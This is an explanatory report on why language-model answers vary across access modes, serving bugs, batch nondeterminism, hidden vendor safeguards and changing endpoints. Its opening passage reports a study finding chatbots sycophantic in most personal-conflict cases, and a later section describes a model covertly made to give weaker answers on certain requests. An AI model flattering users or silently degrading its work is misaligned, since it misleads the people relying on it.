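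Most researchers test models through the API, which can give a misleading picture of what ChatGPT's users receive. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares responses to the same accounts of personal conflicts sent through the API and through consumer interfaces. The accounts included 1,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong and 1,000 in which they had cleared the poster, each paired with a version told from the other side. The paper uses a broad measure of sycophancy that includes softened criticism as well as taking the user's side. ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6 percent of cases in the consumer interface and 63.6 percent through the API. Claude and Gemini showed smaller or similar gaps in the same direction, while DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its consumer interface.

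Klem and Peters suspect that consumer products add instructions to be warm, and they cite a study in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic. Their experiment can't separate the effects of the vendor's prompt from those of its filters, routing or other layers, so the extra flattery in ChatGPT could come from any of them.

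## Claude in August and September 2025: faults in the serving stack

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual feedback and began investigating only in late August. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the decline came entirely from three bugs in the serving stack.

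Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The company wants every customer to get equally good answers whatever the platform, so it has to check each infrastructure change on all platforms and configurations.

| Fault | Models | In force (2025) | Reach |
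|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed from September 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Foreign characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 (Opus), August 25 to September 2 (Sonnet) | Not given; Anthropic's API only |
| The software dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku), to September 12 (Opus 3) | Not given; Anthropic's API only |

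Two of these faults did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI. The routing error affected them much less, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

Anthropic announced too early that the trouble was over. A status notice of September 9, quoted by Willison (2025), described the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 problems as resolved. But the company didn't roll back the faulty sampling code for Opus 3 until September 12, and it didn't finish the routing fix on its own platforms and Vertex AI until September 16. Bedrock still lacked the fix when the postmortem came out.

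### Short requests on long-context servers

In August, Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a million-token context and had configured separate servers for that version. From August 5, its routing software sent some short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. The postmortem doesn't explain why the servers did worse on short text. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the number of misrouted requests. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests reached 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

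Anthropic reports that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. That seems a lot for a fault that began with 0.8 percent of requests, but a small share of requests can reach many users. If each request has an independent chance *q* of going wrong, the chance that a user with *n* requests gets at least one bad answer is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

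With *q* at 0.8 percent, 45 requests give a chance of about 30 percent. A coding agent can easily send 45 requests in an afternoon, because it needs a new one after each tool call.

But the match with Anthropic's 30 percent is a coincidence, because the requests were not independent. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a user, it would probably answer the follow-up requests too. Suppose 1,000 users send 45 requests each and 360 of the 45,000 requests (0.8 percent) go to the wrong server. The table compares independent routing with sticky routing in which each misrouting lasts for 15 requests.

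| | Users with a bad answer | Misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routing | About 303 | 1.2 |
| Sticky routing | At most 24 | At least 15 |

For the same share of bad requests, sticky routing affects fewer users but is much worse for each of them. One user may get a whole session of poor answers while a colleague with the same settings gets none, so their reports contradict each other. Many Claude Code users must have sent far more than 45 requests during the month. If each user had sent 300 independently routed requests, 91 percent of users would have been affected even at the original rate, so the reported 30 percent suggests that the bad requests were clustered.

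Sticky routing also makes a developer's tests less informative. Forty-five test requests in one session may all go to the same server, so they are closer to one trial than to 45. Asking again in the same conversation is a poor check for the same reason.

### Foreign characters in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

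This fault was easy to recognise, but Anthropic took eight days to identify it and roll back the change. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The check would not have caught the sampling bug that Anthropic introduced at almost the same time, because that bug produced ordinary words in the right language.

### How the most probable token disappeared

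Anthropic uses top-p sampling to choose Claude's next token. It samples from only the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This prevents Claude from occasionally picking a nonsensical token.

Suppose the kettle shop's assistant has written "You can return it within" and the threshold is 0.99. The probabilities in the table are invented. The 32-bit column shows them at higher precision, and the 16-bit column shows them rounded to bf16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

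| Next token | 32-bit probability | 16-bit probability | Running total (32-bit) | Chance of being drawn | Chance if "60" is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4630 | 0.4629 | 0.4630 | 46.7% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.4625 | 0.4629 | 0.9255 | 46.6% | 87.5% |
| 14 | 0.0660 | 0.0659 | 0.9915 | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| sixty | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | 0.9975 | 0% | 0% |
| All others | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1.0000 | 0% | 0% |

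Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU's processor is built for 32, so the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then identify different ones. For example, if "60" is the most probable token at 32 bits but ties with "30" at 16 bits, the software might pick "30" in a 16-bit step. Because of this mismatch, the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration.

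Anthropic had noticed the missing token in December 2024, in requests at temperature zero, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch between the two precisions. It also removed the workaround, since the cause seemed to be gone.

The workaround had been hiding another bug. Finding the most probable tokens is slow when a model is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. The bug could have removed "60" even if the model had given it a probability of 95 percent, rather than the near-tie shown in the table.

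The bug was very hard to reproduce because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and found reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too, as a precaution.

Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact search, which turned out to take much less time than it once had. The change slightly altered which tokens pass the top-p threshold, so even a correct fix could affect a product's output when its developer had changed nothing. Anthropic advised that a few users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

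### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this happened because its evaluations were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For instance, a coding agent that writes a wrong character may see the error message and correct the line, so the task still counts as solved.

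A rough calculation shows how little a benchmark could have detected. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of 500 questions right, and misrouting doubles its error rate from 20 to 40 percent. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, the expected score falls by 0.16 points. The standard error of the score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 1.8 points. Even in the worst hour, with 16 percent of requests misrouted, the expected drop would be 3.2 points, which could occur by chance in a single run.

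To detect a fault, a benchmark also has to run through the faulty part of the system. If engineers send the questions straight to a correctly configured server, they can't detect an error in the router. Anthropic therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised to develop evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. Anthropic had also failed to connect the spike in complaints on August 29 with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked routine.

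Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search for the bugs. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often had a complaint without the conversation they needed to reproduce the bug. Anthropic defended the rules, promised tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy protections, and asked users to keep sending bad answers through the feedback buttons.

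Outsiders criticised the testing more than the delay. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who said unit tests seemed to be missing. These tests check one small piece of code against a known right answer. Hearn has a point, since a program can compare an approximate search with an exact one on the same numbers, without any benchmark of answer quality. But if a bug appears only with certain surrounding operations, the code could pass such a test in isolation, so Anthropic would have needed to run the test inside the full system and at many batch sizes. Unit tests and evaluations both missed the 2026 faults in Claude Code's harness.

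Many users had suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save computing power. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged capacity problems through much of July and August, according to InfoQ. The postmortem contains no evidence that Anthropic lowered quality deliberately, though outsiders can't check the servers. But load can affect an answer even if nobody decides to lower quality, because the number of waiting requests influences the batch size, and the top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes.

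### Different answers from a correct server

Batch size can change an answer even when nothing is broken and the temperature is zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Anthropic warns in its API reference that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.0, whereas Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

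Anthropic's warning better describes how most servers behave. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds in pairs, it gets 1,000 (rounded from 1,004) and 8, then rounds their sum of 1,008 to 1,010.

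The order of addition depends on the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together to keep its chips busy. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, the GPU splits it between two processors, each of which adds one pair. Four rows are enough work for the GPU to give each processor whole rows, which it adds from left to right. With the numbers above, the same customer's row would add up to 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

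*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a simple test that counts against the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. But when the researchers multiplied one row on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048, the results for that row differed. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore produces the same outputs, but no customer can arrange this because other customers send the rest of the requests.

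The researchers then measured the effect on text. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

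Rounding can change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost equally probable, which is why the answers agreed for so long. Once one token differs, each later token depends on a text that is already different. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Often, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after it the two versions usually diverged again almost at once.

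Both birthplaces are correct, but such differences are not always harmless. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs also affect outputs, with the largest effects in reasoning models. In these models, an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and so to a different answer.

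A repeated request can get a different answer even when the server processes requests one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the effect of caching. When part of a prompt is already in the cache, the server groups the remaining calculations differently, which can change the answer.

### The cost of identical answers

The remedy is to make the calculations batch-invariant, so that a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. This rules out some of the methods that make the server fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

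The developers of SGLang, another serving program, adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent with the two faster of SGLang's three attention programs. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and users have to switch it on. Users of vLLM also have to switch the feature on, and it was still in beta in November 2026, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*.

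A vendor with many customers has a further reason to leave deterministic inference off, because one request that needs it can slow down the others in the same batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, so output fell by 56 percent, from 931 to about 415 tokens a second.

Researchers have since found cheaper methods, each with its own drawback:

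- *LLM-42* generates text the fast way, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size for the requests that need a guarantee, and rewrites anything that doesn't match. The extra work grows with the share of such requests.
- *CoRun* fills up each batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes while the model is writing. This raised output by 15 to 324 percent compared with batch-invariant software, but it wastes a lot of computation when few requests are waiting.
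- *Detent* keeps the fast calculations and fixes only the choice between them, which normally depends on the batch. It needed 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Engineers have to tune it to each kind of traffic.

These figures come from different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that the early slowdowns came largely from unoptimised software. The Chinese company DeepSeek went furthest, designing batch-invariant calculations into both the training and the serving of its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead for generating text as negligible.

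DeepSeek's reasons were debugging, stability and consistent behaviour after training, rather than identical answers for customers. Training is probably the strongest incentive. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the answers and another calculates how to adjust the model, and small numerical differences between the two can make training collapse. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, training collapsed when the two programs differed slightly, but not when they agreed exactly.

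Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical outputs from a batch-invariant server only for one kind of hardware, one version of the software and one way of dividing the model between chips. Anthropic could therefore adopt such a method on Trainium, GPUs and TPUs and still give three different answers to one prompt. The answers could also be wrong, since a server can repeat a mistake exactly. But a mistake that repeats exactly is easier to find. With a fixed batch size, the top-k bug might have caused the same failure often enough for Anthropic's engineers to catch it sooner.

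## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: vendor interventions that users could not see

The faults in Claude's serving stack in 2025 were accidental, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately set up a new model, Claude Fable 5, to give weaker answers to certain requests without telling the user. It disclosed the policy in a 319-page document and, after an outcry, announced within two days that it would make the measure visible. A month later, OpenAI faced complaints about hidden changes to GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time.

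### The fourth safeguard

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. To release the model to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch post of June 9, Anthropic listed three risky areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). It promised to tell users whenever it switched models, and reported that switches occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

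The post did not mention a fourth safeguard, which appeared only in the system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. It covered requests for help building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original.

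Anthropic named three possible methods. It could alter the prompt, fine-tune a small number of the model's weights, or apply steering vectors, which change the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. None of these methods changes the developer's request, the model name or the effort setting.

The last column of the table shows the current arrangement, as described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

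| Subject of the request | At launch | Notice at launch | Now, in Claude's apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer |
| Building frontier language models | A weakened Fable 5 answered | No | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |

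Anthropic estimated that the hidden measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. For those organisations, the share of requests affected could be much higher. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, the measure would affect 30 percent of their requests. Companies that train models probably send far more requests than average, which would lower the share. At ten times the average volume, it would be 3 percent.

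Anthropic expected the measure to have little effect beyond the restricted work, but limiting a model in one area can have side effects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The company says that the version it launched did not increase the signs of distress it had seen alongside those failures, but this does not establish that the failures were gone.

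### The case for hiding it and the case against

Critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy, which need different defences. Anthropic defended the restriction by arguing that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier also restricts people who ignore the terms.

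Many researchers thought Anthropic was protecting its lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a more sympathetic commentary on the forum LessWrong, considers the restriction legitimate even if the motive was partly competitive, and calls only the secrecy a serious mistake.

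Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to see what it catches, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with "very few false positives". The narrower target is an advantage because a broad filter would also catch ordinary machine learning work.

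But when a model has a hidden limit, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model can't do better or the vendor has weakened it. This doubt extends well beyond the 0.03 percent. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the measure, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. Users also can't report false positives they never see, so Anthropic would have lost a source of corrections. Outsiders would have struggled to notice if the measure expanded.

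The same essay asks why Anthropic did not also hide its safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat. Anthropic doesn't answer this in its statement.

Anthropic had disclosed that the measure existed, though a vendor can weaken a model without telling anyone. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed it was the first time the company had announced such an intervention. Still, anyone who read only the launch post would have expected a notice whenever a safeguard took effect. Anthropic had also said in its April postmortem on Claude Code that it never intentionally degrades its models. That statement concerned general quality rather than restricted uses, but a hidden limit makes any such assurance harder to believe.

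Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. It warned Goldman that this change might cause more false positives for users. One commenter on the LessWrong essay had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

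The extra false positives may not have lasted. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed this safeguard among those with low volumes of false positives. That weakens the case for having hidden it, though the volume may be low partly because few people do this kind of work.

Making the measure visible did not satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, had called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Interconnects later praised the quick change but said that it did not fully repair trust.

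### What a hidden limit does to a test

Even an announced fallback changes a benchmark score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0 percent for Mythos 5, 84.3 percent for Fable 5 and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8. In 20.9 percent of Fable's trials, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

Let *f* be the share of trials in which a safeguard intervenes, *A* the average score in the other trials and *B* the average score in the affected ones. The overall score is

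S = (1 − f)·A + f·B

If the affected trials had been typical, with *A* at 88.0 and *B* at 82.7, Fable would have scored 86.9. Its actual score implies a *B* of about 70, assuming that the unaffected trials went as well as they did for Mythos. The safeguards may have triggered more often on harder tasks, or changing models partway through may have lowered the score. With so few tasks, chance could also explain much of the gap.

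A tester can ask these questions because Anthropic reports each switch. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built support for this into its evaluation software. The software can run a named fallback model; otherwise, it records that a classifier refused the request and, where available, the reason. If the intervention is hidden, the tester sees only *S*. A score of 84.3 could then come from a model that is slightly worse at everything or from a better model that a safeguard sometimes limits.

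A general benchmark can also miss the problem. If none of its tasks involves training language models, the hidden safeguard never triggers and the model's score is unaffected. A team that builds training infrastructure and chose the model for that score would then get weaker answers in its daily work.

Hidden safeguards also make debugging harder. Suppose a team runs the same test set every month. In June the safeguard affects 10 percent of requests. The vendor then adjusts its classifier, and in July the safeguard affects 40 percent. If an affected answer scores 20 points lower, the average falls by 6 points. The team changed its system prompt between the two runs, so it blames the prompt and may spend days rewriting it. Restoring the old prompt would eventually show that the new one didn't cause the drop, but it wouldn't reveal what did.

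### GPT-5.6 Sol in July

In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that OpenAI had lowered the model's internal reasoning budget, and OpenAI referred to an experiment. Such a budget is easy to change without users seeing it, because customers choose an effort level and OpenAI decides how much reasoning that level allows. Raschka lists six levels for GPT-5.6: Light, Medium, High, Extra High, Max and Ultra.

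Published results depend on these labels too. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Sol "with max reasoning" beat Fable 5 on an index of coding agents at less than half the cost. If a vendor reduced the reasoning behind a label for some customers, its published score would no longer apply to them, even though they would still be sending the same request to the same model.

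Vendors have a reason not to tell participants in an experiment which version they have, because people who know they have the cheaper setting may rate it lower for that reason alone. But a vendor can announce a test without revealing who is in which group, and can publish the result afterwards. Anthropic had at least announced the lower default effort in Claude Code.

A Codex user could not easily have blamed any decline that month on reasoning alone, because several other things changed within days. On July 12, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board", with the impact still "to be quantified and shared" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI also temporarily lifted a five-hour usage limit and reset users' allowances, which probably increased the load on its servers.

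The next day, the limit on how much text Sol could receive in Codex fell from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 (Vaughan 2026, *The 272K Reality*). Codex uses 95 percent of the limit, so the usable space fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400, although OpenAI's specification for the model gives 1.05 million. Release notes on July 18 described the lower number as a correction. Vaughan points out that it matches a threshold in OpenAI's price list, above which input costs twice as much and output one and a half times as much. The lower limit may have spared some users a higher charge, but users who needed the space could not choose to keep it.

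After July 13, a session of 300,000 tokens no longer fit. Codex has to compact such a session by replacing older material with something shorter. The model can then lose the reasons for its earlier edits, as happened with the cache bug in Claude Code, and this looks like careless reasoning to the user.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* compares two harnesses on a series of puzzles. Sol scored roughly three times as high, with about a sixth of the output tokens, when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. The way a harness handles old material can therefore change performance a great deal while the weights and the effort label stay the same. Since compaction helped in this test, the smaller window in Codex did not necessarily make the answers worse.

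Codex also became slower. In one user's log, which Vaughan cites, the average request took 17.95 seconds on July 12 and 59.26 seconds on July 19. Cutting the reasoning budget should by itself make answers faster, so the slowdown suggests another cause, such as overloaded servers or more frequent compaction. Vaughan attributes both the smaller window and the delays to limits in OpenAI's infrastructure. That is plausible, but the evidence for the delays comes from a single user, who first suggested server load as a guess.

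### What vendors now disclose

Anthropic now reports its fallbacks in detail. In its apps, users see a notice when the model changes, and a label shows which model answered. Through the API, a refused request returns the reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "frontier_llm" for work on competing models. Another model takes over only if the developer has asked for that, and the response then names that model and includes a record of every attempt.

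Developers can still overlook these reports. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a monitor that tracks only errors will miss a refusal, because refusals arrive with the status code for success. After a fallback, Anthropic's servers may also send later requests in the conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Those responses have no marker for a switch, because no model refused on those turns, so the developer has to check the model's name in each response.

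The classifiers also check files, web search results and the model's memory, so a page that the kettle shop's assistant retrieves could cause a refusal even if the customer asked only about a cracked lid. By default, Anthropic chooses the replacement model and can change it. A developer who wants to test the replacement beforehand can name up to three models instead.

OpenAI was more open about its next change to Sol. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 6, 2026) announced a version tuned for everyday conversation and a slider for choosing how much the model thinks. The new version kept the old name, but OpenAI said that Sol was not changing in Codex or in Work, its product for longer tasks. A developer who tests a prompt in ChatGPT and then runs it in Codex can therefore know that the two versions differ.

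Experiments on live traffic remain harder to see. Anthropic's response fields show when a safety classifier refused a request and which model answered, but they would look the same if the company reduced the thinking behind "high" effort for a tenth of its customers. A developer in that tenth could detect the change only by running repeated tests.

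## Whether a model name identifies one system: two months of OpenAI endpoints

A developer who doesn't want to run repeated tests might rely on identifiers from the vendor. Vendors offer pinned model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which are supposed to always refer to the same version. OpenAI has also returned a short code with its responses, called system_fingerprint, to identify the backend configuration that served the request. It advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed. In spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether such a name or code identifies a single system.

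### 69,600 identical requests

They call a name a stable reference if it leads to the same configuration every time someone uses it within a given context, such as a period, a country or a group of users. If r(i; c) is the configuration that the name *i* reaches on occasion *c*, then *i* is stable over the context *C* when

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

with the same *s* throughout. A name can therefore be stable for a week and unstable over a year. Ordinary software often uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which is stable by construction because a changed file gets a different hash. A model name has no such link to what runs behind it.

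Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, in runs of 100 requests. They used one US account, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, so any variation in the identifiers had to come from OpenAI.

| Model name | Different identifiers | Share of the commonest one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
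| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The last column limits how often two requests can agree. If *p*ₖ is the share of identifier *k*, the chance that two randomly chosen requests to one name have the same identifier is

Σₖ pₖ² ≤ p_max · Σₖ pₖ = p_max

Two requests to the same model name agree at most 18.8 percent of the time for the most stable name and at most 7.2 percent for gpt-4.1. These figures pool requests from the whole two months, so two requests sent a minute apart may agree much more often.

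The identifiers still followed a pattern. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of them with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's documentation that gpt-4o points to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name. Pinned names therefore seem to keep the versions apart, and the variation probably comes from whatever runs each version.

### New identifiers and new answers

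A new identifier doesn't necessarily mean different answers. It may reflect a software update or another kind of chip, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what changes it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly, using the probabilities that models gave to their first token. It detected no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the name with 129 identifiers in the later survey. The two studies cover different months, and the 2025 paper set a high threshold for reporting a change, so it could have missed small shifts. Still, its result is a good reason not to treat each of the 129 identifiers as a separate model.

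They did find 37 suspected changes at other companies, 34 of them in open-weight models. They also found one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a model can change at one host and not at another.

Developers are also losing the identifier. By May 2026, OpenAI's documentation marked it as deprecated, and the newer Responses API did not return it.

People were already arguing over what counts as a change in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and reported that its behaviour had changed. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions rather than one version changing under a fixed name. Critics of the study replied that a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. For example, a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code will fail a test that runs the reply as it stands, even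 if it programs as well as before.

### A two-sample test in full

A server that is working correctly can still answer identical requests differently, so an outside test has to compare samples of replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that have no right answer, such as choosing one of several colours or numbers. Each model chooses some options more often than others, and those options differ between models. The test is designed for relays, companies that resell access to other vendors' models and may substitute a cheaper one. A developer could also use it to compare an endpoint's replies on two dates.

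The auditor puts each question to a trusted endpoint 1,000 times and stores the counts, then puts it to the endpoint under test 50 times. Here are invented counts for a question with three colours:

| Answer | Trusted endpoint, 1,000 replies | Tested endpoint, 50 replies | Expected in the 50 | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 620 | 22 | 30.6 | 2.52 |
| Blue | 250 | 15 | 12.6 | 0.47 |
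| Green | 130 | 13 | 6.8 | 5.91 |

If the endpoints behave alike, the best estimate of the share of "red" comes from all the replies together. It is 642 out of 1,050, or 61.1 percent, so the 50 replies should contain about 30.6 reds. The chi-squared statistic compares each observed count *O* with its expected count *E*, for both endpoints and all three colours:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The total is 8.90. With three possible answers, the p-value (the chance that two identical endpoints would differ at least this much) is approximately exp(−8.90 / 2), or 1.2 percent.

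On its own, this question would lead an auditor working at the usual 5 percent level to reject the endpoint. But the full test has five questions, which give chance five opportunities to produce a small p-value. Miao and colleagues combine the five values like this:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

A very small p-value produces a very large term, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. Suppose the other four questions give 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Then *T* is 5.4 and the combined p-value is 0.059, so the auditor does not reject. If the second question had given 0.04 instead of 0.20, the combined p-value would be 0.047 and the auditor would reject.

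Token probabilities contain far more information per request. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the top candidates (up to 20, depending on the host). They average these for each token over a sample of requests. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two samples, and there are *n* tokens, the test statistic is

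S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To judge whether *S* is large, they shuffle the requests into two random groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. In laboratory tests on five open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14. However, the method needs token probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter returned them. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's recent ones don't, so the method doesn't work on many of the models developers now use.

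### Honest variation

A sensitive test also reacts when a host serves the right model with harmless changes, such as a different temperature or an extra system prompt. Miao and colleagues tried 26 such changes. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, their test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69 percent of the time, but it often rejected the other three models. After larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, it rejected GPT-6 Sol every time. A developer can therefore conclude from a rejection that something has changed, but not that the model has.

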